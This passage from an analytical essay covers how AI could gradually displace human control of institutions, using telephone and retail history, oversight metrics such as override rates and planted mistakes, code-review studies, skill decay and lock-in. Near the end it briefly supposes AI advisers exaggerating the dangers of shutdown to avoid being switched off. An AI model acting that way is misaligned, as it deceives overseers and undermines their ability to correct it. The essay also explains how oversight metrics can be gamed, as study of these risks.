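Automating one task makes the company worse off, so it can't reach the cheapest arrangement through small profitable steps. It has to pay for the whole change at once, which is worthwhile only if the market is large enough or the machines are good enough.

Size mattered even more for telephones, because a network of Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. Operators therefore struggled most in big cities, where automatic switches saved the most. By 1940, 98% of the fifty largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of those ranked lower. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of the delay after 1919 to the small savings in small places. Santa Catalina, for example, had only about 2,000 residents when its operators left.

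The Fisher–Pry law fits the later part of this history but not the beginning. Fitted to the figures for 1930 and 1940, it implies that dial service would cover 99% of the system by about 1976. But it also implies a share of about 12% in 1919, when AT&T was just opening its first dial exchange, and it can't explain the thirty years before that.

AT&T modified itself from within and remained the same company. The change spread gradually across the country, but most towns in the study switched completely in a single day. Local telephone companies then employed almost 50% fewer operators and about 30% fewer people overall, though they hired more clerks and mechanics to do the remaining work.

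New companies did have a chance to replace AT&T. Thousands of independent telephone companies started after Bell's original patents ran out in 1894, and some of them installed Strowger's switch long before AT&T did. But AT&T bought many of the independents and refused to connect others to its network. The unconnected companies' customers could not call most other people, which limited the benefit of a better switch. This lasted until 1913, when a settlement with the government effectively made AT&T a regulated monopoly.

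Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that monopoly explains the slow pace. Regulators let AT&T earn a return on its investments, which encouraged it to buy machines, and competing companies would each have had fewer customers to spread the cost over. In Britain and Australia, state-run postal services operated the telephones and took about as long to automate them. Both countries opened an automatic exchange in 1912, but Britain closed its last manual exchange in 1976 and Australia in 1991. But all three countries protected their main telephone company from most competition, so the comparison does not show what would have happened in an open market.

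### Shops that closed instead of changing

In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan followed individual American shops through the 1990s, a decade of rapid technological change in retail. They found that virtually all the growth in output per worker came from productive new shops displacing much less productive ones that closed, rather than from existing shops improving. In manufacturing, by contrast, improvements at plants that stayed open contributed much more of the growth.

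Suppose a town has ten shops of equal size. Eight sell $100 of goods per hour of work and two sell $60, so the average is $92. If those two close and two new shops that sell $140 replace them, the average rises to $108. The town's productivity has grown by 17%, although no individual shop has improved.

The new technology probably contributed to this pattern. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that shops got the full benefit of barcode scanners only if they also had inventory software, trained staff and suppliers who labelled their goods. A chain can work out such a system once and build every new branch around it, while the owner of a single shop has to work it out alone. Shops are also easy to open, since a retailer needs a site and some stock, and customers can try a new shop without giving up their old one.

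Large, established national chains opened many of the productive new shops, and many of the shops that closed were single-shop businesses. An established insurer could do something similar by setting up an AI-only subsidiary and closing its old offices. Statistics on offices would then show replacement, even though the same board still controlled the business.

### What decided between retrofit and replacement

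These cases differ mostly because of how much the new technology required a new layout, how long the old equipment lasted, and who could enter the market.

| | Need for a new layout | Life of the old equipment | Entry | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Farms** | Low at first, since a tractor could pull a plough as horses did | Ten years or more for a horse | Limited by land | Most farms changed gradually, and some absorbed others |
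| **Factories** | High | Decades | Open to anyone with capital | Poor results from retrofits, then new plants |
| **Telephones** | High | Long, and the whole network had to fit together | Nearly closed after 1913 | One company converted itself, town by town |
| **Shops** | Fairly high | Short for equipment, longer for buildings | Easy | New shops displaced old ones |

A technology that fits the existing layout favours incumbents, who can add it to what they have. If it needs a new layout, incumbents lose much of their advantage, and newcomers can take their customers unless something keeps the newcomers out. Four cases from one country can't establish this as a general rule, and the cases also differ in other ways, such as how many customers each business needs.

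An office's procedures can limit what it gains from AI, even if AI seems to fit in easily because it can read the same files and write the same letters as the staff. If an insurer's AI processes a claim in a minute but three departments take a week to approve it, the customer still waits a week. A new insurer can leave out the approvals from the start, but an established one has to find out which of them prevent fraud, which the regulator requires and which serve no purpose.

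Long-lived equipment protects incumbents less from AI than it did from electricity. The steam-powered factory in the earlier example survived because its owner had already paid for the building. An employer pays staff every month, so AI that does the same work for $9 instead of $10 saves money immediately. Redundancy pay, old software and the loss of experienced staff's knowledge slow the change, but most of these obstacles don't last as long as a factory. This is one reason to expect AI to spread through offices faster than electricity spread through factories.

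Industries differ most in how easily newcomers can enter. New firms can enter home insurance, but tax offices and supreme courts are more like AT&T after 1913, with little threat from new competitors. They would adopt AI themselves, probably late. Because their procedures depend so closely on one another, a court might go years without changing and then change a great deal at once.

### People and horses

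In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people's role as the most important factor of production would shrink, as the horse's role in farming had shrunk before tractors replaced it completely. His reason, given in 1982, was that earlier machines had replaced muscle, whereas computers were taking over mental work, starting with the simplest (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016).

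Leontief also used horses to criticise how economists usually measure labour productivity, as output divided by hours of work. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, applied the same method to a farm that replaces horses with tractors. If the harvest stays constant while the number of horses falls from twenty to five, output per horse quadruples, but that does not mean horses have become more valuable. Similarly, rising output per worker in a company that adopts AI could mean that its people have become more capable or that it hardly needs them any more.

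People can change occupation much more easily than horses can. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared American cities that adopted dial telephones at different times. Dial service eliminated most operator jobs, which young women had mainly held, but it did not lower employment among later generations of young women. They found work as clerks or in services, some of it in new occupations. The operators themselves, however, were more likely a decade later to be in lower-paid work or to have no job.

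This is good evidence against a general fear of machines, but only limited reassurance about AI. The generation after the operators moved into jobs that no machine could do. A switch that connects telephone calls can't type letters or serve meals, but a general-purpose AI that takes over one kind of office work can often do the next kind too. Horses ran out of alternative work because engines could do most of the kinds of work that horses did.

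Horses also owned nothing and could not vote. When a horse stopped earning its keep, its owner sold or slaughtered it and did not breed another. People who lose their jobs may own homes and shares, and they can elect a government that taxes AI companies and supports the unemployed. Leontief's comparison is therefore a much better guide to what could happen to the demand for labour than to what would happen to people.

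It is less clear how far votes can change the course of a technology. As dial telephones spread, newspapers reported the job losses in town after town, and operators' unions argued against AT&T's executives in congressional hearings. Regulators had power over AT&T's prices, yet the company kept automating for almost forty years after the hearings. Voters had little reason to stop it, though, because the service improved and most people were not operators. A technology that threatened most voters' jobs would meet far more opposition.

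The comparison with horses is least useful for understanding control, because horses never had it. The Mughal emperor in Bengal is a closer comparison, since he kept his title and legal rights while others took over the work of government. People will stay in charge only if ownership and votes still influence what institutions do after AI has taken over the work.

### Whether organisations set the pace

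In *AI 2027*, robot factories outgrow most of the human economy within about two years. By contrast, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They still expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving fast, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work.

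The history of electrification suggests that organisations can be slow to adapt to new technology. Factories had usable electric motors in the 1880s but got most of the benefit in the 1920s, after companies had learnt to build factories differently. AT&T's first thirty years of delay in adopting automatic switches also suggest this, although the switches' limitations contributed. AT&T's tests in the early 1900s found that the switches offered no real savings or better service, and they took about another decade to match operators on speed and errors. Early tractors were too limited to replace horses. In all these cases, the technology was still improving while organisations adapted, so organisational change alone does not explain the delays.

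AT&T knew how to reorganise an exchange by 1919. Most of its ninety-year transition came after that, mainly because a switch for a small town cost too much for what it saved. Small users are unlikely to wait that long for AI, because a village insurance broker can rent the same model as a multinational and pay only for what it uses.

New organisations can also avoid much of the delay. The most productive American shops of the 1990s were newly opened rather than converted from old ones, which closed. Where entry is easy, the pace depends less on how fast incumbents can reorganise than on how fast newcomers can raise money, get permission and win customers. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* are an extreme case, because they have no old factories to convert.

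AI may also speed up reorganisation because, unlike an electric motor, it can help plan and carry out the changes. It can map an office's procedures, rewrite its software and train its staff. People would still have to agree on which jobs to cut and who is responsible for mistakes, which can take longer than the planning. The rapid shift of researcher time to machines at OpenAI shows how quickly an existing organisation can change when few such obstacles remain. But an AI developer is an unusually easy case, since its staff know the technology especially well and work almost entirely on computers.

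The cases therefore support Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan most strongly on courts, ministries and dominant companies, which have complicated procedures and few or no competitors, and least on markets that newcomers can enter, such as home insurance. None of the cases supports the idea that AI could take over the whole economy within two or three years, but none involved a technology that could help manage its own spread. Slow adoption did not save horses or switchboard operators from being replaced. The operators on Santa Catalina lost their jobs overnight, almost sixty years after those in Norfolk began to lose theirs.

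## Warning signs and how early they appear

The telephone operators on Santa Catalina had jobs until the day their exchange closed, so counting operators there would not have given anyone early warning. Comparing their wages with the price of a small automatic switch would have been more informative. Job counts could be just as late a sign if AI-only firms replace human-run ones. Incremental modification should be visible earlier, as people check less of AI's work, but there is no obvious point at which to raise the alarm.

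| Path | Sign | What it measures | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Replacement** | Cost of AI-only against human production | What each kind of firm spends to provide the same service | The firms themselves, and regulators who see their accounts |
| **Replacement** | Market share of AI-only firms | How much business has already moved | Regulators and tax offices, if they know which firms are AI-only |
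| **Replacement** | Trade between AI systems | How far AI-run firms still need people as suppliers and customers | Banks, payment companies and tax offices that collect invoices |
| **Modification** | How often people overrule AI | Whether people still change what the institution does | The institution and its software supplier |
| **Modification** | Review time per decision | How much attention people give to AI's work | The same two, in their software logs |
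| **Modification** | Staff's performance without AI | Fallback capacity | Nobody, until the institution runs a test |

### Costs, market share and trade

Suppose a human-run insurer spends $40 to handle a claim and an AI-only insurer spends $60, but the AI-only insurer's cost falls by 20% a year. It will be $48 after one year and about $38 after two, so a regulator who tracked both figures would have nearly two years' notice. If the cost fell by only 10% a year, the regulator would have almost four years. The regulator would know early that AI-only insurers were likely to become cheaper, but could easily be wrong about when.

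A cost comparison between AI-only and human-run firms has to cover the same quality of service. An AI-only insurer may have a low computing bill but pay many fraudulent claims, which add to its costs. AI developers may also sell below cost to win customers and raise their prices later. Even a real cost advantage may not mean that replacement is close, because licences, habits and long contracts can keep human-run firms in business for years after a cheaper competitor appears.

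Market share is harder to misread in that way, but it changes only once replacement has begun, and forecasts from small early shares are unreliable. The delay is longest where contracts are long. If one in twenty life insurance policies is new each year and AI-only insurers win 40% of the new ones, they will have only 2% of all policies after a year. Regulators would learn more from the share of new business.

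They would also need to know which firms are AI-only, and company registers don't record how much of a firm's work AI does. Sales per employee is a possible substitute, but a firm with few employees may use contractors. AI-only subsidiaries of established insurers would also inflate the figure.

Trade between AI systems could be a sign of Critch's "production web", in which automated companies deal mainly with one another. Two useful measures would be the share of AI-only firms' spending that goes to suppliers that employ people, and the share of their income that comes from households. If both fell year after year, the firms would be growing less dependent on people. These shares would be more informative than a count of transactions between machines, because trading programs on stock exchanges have dealt with one another for decades on behalf of people. However, two firms that passed the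 same money back and forth could still distort them.

### Why jobs can be a late sign

In the model of Imas and colleagues, all the specialists keep their jobs until AI's coordination passes about 0.85, and then they all lose them. Pay falls before that, and relative costs change even earlier. A government that watched only unemployment would therefore get no warning until human-only firms were already closing. The signs appear in this order only under the conditions that produce a sudden drop in jobs in the model. Where people leave firms gradually, job counts are useful much sooner.

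Incremental modification produces many early signals, but each is small. Suppose officials in a benefits office carefully read 80% of the decisions AI makes, and that share falls by two percentage points every quarter. After five years it is 40%. Each quarter looks much like the one before, and real authority shifts to AI just as gradually. The office could decide in advance to stop and investigate when the share reaches 60%. That threshold would be arbitrary, but it would at least force a discussion.

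Fallback capacity comes closest to having a natural threshold. Suppose the office must decide 1,000 cases a week, even when the AI is off, and an experienced official can decide 40 a week without it. The office then needs twenty-five such officials. With twenty-four, it could decide only 960 cases a week, and a backlog would grow for as long as the AI was off. But losing the twenty-fifth official would not disrupt daily work while the AI was running.

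### What an override rate hides

The rate at which people overrule AI seems the most direct measure of whether they still decide. If people choose cases to examine at random and overrule only real mistakes, it is

share overruled = share examined × share wrong × share of those mistakes that people notice

Suppose officials examine 80% of an AI's decisions, 10% of the decisions are wrong, and the officials notice 75% of the mistakes they come across. They would then overrule 6% of all decisions. If the AI improves until only 4% of its decisions are wrong, the rate falls to 2.4%. It also falls to 2.4% if the AI stays the same but the officials examine only 32% of its decisions. An observer who sees only the overrule rate therefore can't tell whether the AI has improved or oversight has sharply declined.

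An institution could tell the two cases apart by planting decisions with known mistakes among the real ones and withdrawing the planted decisions before they took effect. Officials would catch 60% of the planted mistakes in the first case and 24% in the second. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The planted mistakes have to resemble the ones AI makes, because officials who can spot a wrong date of birth may still miss a plausible misreading of the law.

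Review time has a different weakness, because software logs record how long a file was open or waiting, but not whether anyone thought about it. Tests in which staff work without AI are more direct, but managers who know the date in advance can put their best people on duty.

Losing a skill also doesn't always mean losing control. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. Similarly, a tax office doesn't need officials who can do long division quickly, though it does need some who can tell whether an assessment is lawful.

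### A software company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies modification inside a single software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its developers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the company's code. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

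The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests had a label attributing them to AI. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
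|---|---|---|
| At least one person other than the author reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| An AI system reviewed it | 19% | 84% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

These shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests roughly tripled. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 11 had no human reviewer. By the end, there were about 310, of which about 99 had no human reviewer, a ninefold increase. Reviewers were not obviously making less effort, since the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number that reviewer approved without comment roughly doubled.

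AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to a final decision. According to He and colleagues, AI creates a bottleneck by speeding up the writing, so work piles up in front of the reviewers. Someone who tracked only review time might have mistaken this delay for more thorough checking. AI-written pull requests did attract slightly more human comments than comparable ones, though, so part of the extra time may have been real attention.

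This is good evidence of modification in one respect. The company kept its name, its managers and most of its code, while AI took over writing the code and much of the checking within about a year. The study gives no evidence that people lost control of the company, since it doesn't measure who decided which products to build, and letting AI check routine changes may have been sensible. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, although that figure would miss defects that take longer to appear.

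Other explanations are possible. The order to double output put pressure on reviewers that a company adopting AI at its own pace might avoid. The company also did not cap spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper limit rather than an industry average.

A wider sample shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, the same as in early 2024, but the review rate for those with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users of AI account for it. Among the contributors the study calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents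 at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

Heavy review workloads may be the cause of AI use in code review rather than the result. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that people turn to AI reviewers because they have too much to review. In the paper's survey of developers, 79% used AI to help them understand pull requests or guide their review, but at most 23% let it write review comments on its own. Most of these developers were still involved in the checking, though an AI summary may shape what they look for.

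### Conversations with AI

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, looks for loss of influence in ordinary chatbot use. It examines 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's Claude. One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest for three risks: that users would form false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgments in place of their own, or act against their own values. On a test set, over 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

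Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. The study found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had actually adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% that they had acted against their values. It could only count users who revealed this in the same conversation, so the true rates are probably higher.

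In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Conversations shifted towards riskier subjects, but the rates also rose within those subjects. The cause is unclear from the study. New Claude models came out at about that time, users may have become more willing to confide in AI, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

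None of this is direct evidence for either path, because the study examines individuals rather than institutions. Its scale also rates help with technical tasks as harmless, so it would miss most of what happened at the software company. For example, a developer who approved AI's code without reading it would probably not count.

It found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Ratings were also above average where there were signs that users had come to believe something false, but well below average where users had acted against their values, often because those users expressed regret. If a ministry surveyed its staff about a new AI adviser, high satisfaction would therefore not be evidence that people were still in control, because staff could rate the adviser highly while it was misleading them.

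### Pay and call centres

National statistics cover far more people but provide less evidence about causes. An obvious figure to watch is the share of national income that employees receive in pay and benefits.

Labor's share of national income would fall on both paths, because an AI-only insurer pays no salaries and an existing insurer that automates pays fewer, so the figure can't be used to tell the paths apart. It can also fall for reasons other than AI. In the United States it has been drifting down since about 1970, long before AI could do much office work, and a boom in profits can lower it even if no jobs are automated.

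Employees' share of national income can fall even if they receive the same share of what is left after depreciation, the value that buildings and equipment lose each year. This is because gross domestic income, a common measure of national income, includes depreciation. Suppose depreciation is $16 of every $100 of income and employees receive 60% of the remaining $84, or $50.40. Computer chips lose value fast, so a wave of investment in data centres could raise depreciation. If it rises to $18, employees receive 60% of $82, or $49.20, and their share of total income falls by 1.2 percentage points.

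If AI were doing a large part of a country's work, output per hour worked should be rising unusually fast. Without such a rise, a fall in employees' share of income would be weak evidence for either path.

Call centres are a better place to look for warning signs, because AI can already do much of the work. But a fall in employment there could be a sign of either replacement or incremental modification, depending on which organisation employed the people who answered the phones.

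A bank that uses AI instead of its own phone staff has modified itself. If it switches from an outside call centre to an AI service, it has still modified itself, but if the new supplier is an AI-only firm, the switch is also a small case of replacement, because that firm has taken the call centre's business. Employment figures can't distinguish these cases, but records of who wins customer-service contracts could.

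Such a fall could also have causes other than AI. Customers now do many things in an app that they used to do by phone, and companies can move call centres abroad, which lowers employment in one country and raises it in another.

### What outsiders are allowed to see

Most signs of modification are in the records of the institution that is changing. An AI developer is an important example, since it may hand its own research to its models before other companies hand over anything comparable. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows how much an outside group can learn when the company cooperates.

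METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it provided free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index of many benchmarks, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

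Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind this. METR states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers speed up. This is plausible, since a company that published a faster way to do research would lose its advantage. But it also means that companies may most want to withhold the evidence that would be most useful to the public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow the research down, and he suggests that Congress should ask for the full report.

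METR had some protection against the redactions making its report misleading. It could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list in general terms the important evidence it had to leave out, so readers know roughly what is missing. Seeing the redacted evidence would not have settled everything, because METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

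Even a threshold a company sets for itself can be hard to apply. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, compared the assessment with Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had apparently passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

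The assessment is evidence for incremental modification, because the research is changing inside a company that keeps its name, staff and owners. But it measures how fast models improve and how much AI contributes, not who chooses the research directions. Anthropic's managers might still choose all of them. To find out, METR would have needed data such as how often staff reject projects that Claude proposes, and whether they could explain why the projects they accepted succeeded.

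### An index, and the problem with publishing one

In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, Kulveit's co-author on the original argument, mentioned a proposed Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would measure how much influence people are losing over time. The project was then at an early stage.

*Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a post by a coauthor of Kulveit et al., raises basic open questions about such an index: which features of the world it should include, how to measure them, and how to account for important things that nobody can measure. The post describes the index as the project its author most wanted to do but was making no effort to start.

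The first obstacle is a lack of data. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) note in *The Agentic Economy* that no comparable worldwide data exist on which tasks firms delegate to AI or how often people override it. They rely instead on figures that are easy to find, such as investment in AI and the number of industrial robots. But a country can buy many robots without its people losing any control, so an index built from such figures would mostly track how much AI a country uses.

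Averaging can also hide a loss of control in one area. Suppose an index scores human control in five areas from 0 to 100, and each starts at 80. If the score for courts falls to 40 while the other four rise to 90, the average is still 80. Publishing the five scores separately would be safer, even if that attracted less attention.

The most serious problem begins once people act on the index. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a regulator required a person to review at least 90% of AI's decisions, a company could meet the requirement by having staff just click "approve". At the software company, people already approved about half of all pull requests without comment. A minimum override rate would be no better, because staff could meet it by changing the wording of letters.

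A target can mislead even when nobody games it. He and colleagues looked for signs that the company's developers had gamed theirs, for example by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the typical pull request nearly doubled in size. Developers seem to have met the target mostly through real work. But because the target counted only merged pull requests, it didn't show that human review had fallen. An index of human control could mislead in the same way if institutions improved whatever it counted and neglected the rest.

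Some measures are harder to fake. A company can't easily pretend to catch planted mistakes if outside inspectors choose them and change them every time. It could still prepare for the kinds of mistakes it expects, so the inspectors would have to vary the kind as well as the examples. They would also need access to the company's live systems, which few companies would grant voluntarily.

The post on research projects raises the possibility that governments won't want an accurate index of their own institutions, since they could eventually have reasons to reduce people's influence. A tax office that scored badly might stop publishing its override rate or change what counts as an override. Courts and legislatures could order it to keep the old definition if they still had people who understood what the figures measured.

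## What could be undone, and at what cost

Warning signs help only if people can still act on them, for instance by taking work back from AI. Lock-in is a state in which going back would require more sacrifice than anyone with the power to decide will accept. It rarely begins on a particular day, because the sacrifice required tends to grow gradually. Nobody has to make that sacrifice, or even estimate it, until they want to go back.

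### Why going back is harder than going forward

A small insurer that has handed its claims to AI might have to spend $300,000 once to recruit and train new claims staff. At a 10% annual cost of capital, that is equivalent to paying $30,000 a year. The insurer will therefore return to human staff only if they would save it more than $30,000 a year compared with AI, counting wages, mistakes and lost customers. If they would save it only $20,000 a year, it will keep the AI, even though it would have kept its original staff if it still had them.

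Switching to the AI cost less than switching back would. If installing it cost $50,000, the AI had to be better by only $5,000 a year to justify the change. Between that threshold and the one for switching back, the insurer keeps whichever arrangement it already has. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that the outcome depends on past conditions as well as present ones.

If the former staff retire or forget how to do the work, returning it to people might cost $1 million, and people would have to outperform the AI by more than $100,000 a year to justify the switch. The insurer could end up in this position even if the AI never improved.

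Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, worked out this logic for firms that enter or leave a market at a sunk cost, which they can't recover. Uncertainty pushes the thresholds further apart, because an owner who waits may learn that the switch is unnecessary. Suppose people are better by $40,000 a year now, and next year that advantage will either rise or fall by $30,000, with equal probability, and then stay fixed. Going back at once is worth $100,000 on average, which is the value of $40,000 a year for ever at 10% ($400,000) minus the $300,000 cost of going back. Waiting a year is worth about $182,000, because the insurer then spends the money only if the advantage has risen to $70,000. The insurer therefore waits, even though the advantage already exceeds the $30,000 a year that would justify going back if there were no uncertainty.

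| Cost of restoring the staff | Advantage people need if it will stay the same | Advantage people need if it may rise or fall by $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $30,000 a year | $55,000 a year |
| $1 million | $100,000 a year | $125,000 a year |

Dixit found that hysteresis, where a decision persists after the conditions that prompted it have reversed, is significant even when sunk costs are small. AI changes so fast that an owner nearly always has a reason to wait another year before reversing a decision to adopt it.

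These thresholds include only the insurer's own gains. Human adjusters might be worth $80,000 a year to policyholders who want someone to argue with, but if they are worth only $10,000 to the company, it will keep using AI. Most of the harm from losing control to AI also falls outside any single company. A government can take the wider benefit into account, and it can usually borrow at a lower rate. At 3% interest, a restoration cost of $1 million is equivalent to $30,000 a year, compared with $100,000 at 10%.

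People could also go back without restoring everything. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a civilisation recovering from collapse need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies. Similarly, people could regain control of an insurer without rehiring every adjuster, if they had enough staff who knew the business to judge the AI's work, change its instructions and switch to another supplier. That would be cheaper than a full return.

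### How fast skills fade

Some of the best evidence on lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with 648 done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors did the examinations in both periods, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

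The share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% to 22.4%. Differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain the drop. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, so even then they did no better than before they had the AI.

The fall may have had other causes. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent on each one, and busier doctors might have missed more with or without AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and these are the adenomas that matter most for preventing cancer.

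A Norwegian trial came closer to testing a return to human work. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after giving it up, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI, but after giving it up they were no better or worse than at the start, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

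Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the AI much, since it did not improve their results. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and all of them were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

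The two studies together are mildly reassuring about doctors who use AI for a few months. They provide little evidence about doctors who have used it for ten years, or who trained with it from the start. The doctors in both studies also kept doing colonoscopies themselves, while an adjuster whose work AI has taken over gets no practice. Even so, people can retain a skill for some time. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* found that after a year, beginners still had about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors, though the second estimate is very uncertain.

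An institution can lose a skill faster than its staff forget it, because people leave. The benefits office in the earlier example needed 25 experienced officials to keep up with its cases when the AI was off. If it starts with 100, recruits nobody and loses 10% of those remaining each year, it will have only 23 after fourteen years. Once the last of them leaves, the office will also have no one to train new recruits, and going back will suddenly become much harder.

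### Equipment and the organisations that depend on AI

An American farmer who wanted to give up tractors in 1960 would have needed horses, harness and land to grow feed, and the country had far less of all three than in 1920. Breeding more horses would have taken years, since a foal can't do heavy work until it is about three. Offices have less equipment to lose, but they can still get rid of paper files, close training centres and cancel the software that staff used. An AI system may also organise an insurer's records in a way that suits other AI systems but that people can't follow.

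Much of the disruption from returning work to people could fall on other organisations. Suppose the benefits office's AI exchanges information with banks, landlords and the tax office within seconds. If officials took over and needed a week for each case, tenants would miss rent payments and banks would refuse loans. The office's caseload might also have grown from 1,000 a week to 10,000 since people last ran it, so even all its former staff could not keep up.

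If hospitals, food distribution and payments all depended on AI in this way, switching it off could kill people. Anyone with the authority to switch it off would then have a good reason not to, even if every system would shut down on command.

The argument is strongest against switching everything off at once. A government could take back one office at a time and leave the AI running elsewhere. But a gradual return can face the same obstacle that delayed automatic telephone exchanges. In Feigenbaum and Gross's example of two linked tasks, mixing manual and automatic work cost more than doing both by hand. A company that went back one task at a time would therefore pay more partway through than it would once both tasks were manual again.

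### Groups that profit, and legal rights for AI

AI suppliers, shareholders of automated companies and customers who benefit from lower prices would have reasons to oppose a return to human staff. The former staff would have reasons to support one, but after a few years many would have found other jobs or retired, and their union might no longer exist. Opponents could keep the public unsure whether switching AI off was dangerous, as tobacco companies did about the harm from smoking, without needing to prove that it was. AI advisers trying to avoid being switched off could help them by exaggerating the risks.

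People could also keep opposing a shutdown after their original reason no longer applies. An official might first defend an AI system because switching it off would interrupt that month's payments. After years of defending it, the official might treat keeping it on as a goal in itself, even if switching it off would no longer interrupt payments.

Laws could entrench AI further. A legislature might give AI systems a right not to be shut down without good cause, perhaps because many people believed that the systems could suffer. Rights to own property, vote or hold office would make a return to human control harder still, because AI systems would then own some of the assets and have a say in the decision. If the law let companies operate without any human director, those companies might have no person with the authority to order a change.

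A legislature could repeal the legal rights it had granted to AI systems, so those rights alone would not make disempowerment permanent. Repeal would be much harder if AI systems could vote on it, or if a constitution put their rights beyond amendment, as Germany's does with human dignity. Repeal could also come too late if developers had already responded to a right against shutdown by building systems that nobody could switch off.

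Legal protection is the most speculative source of lock-in, because AI systems cannot vote or own property today. But companies can own property, make contracts and go to court, no matter how many people work there. An insurer that automated completely would keep these rights, so its AI managers could use some legal protections without any new law about AI.

### Rivals that keep their AI

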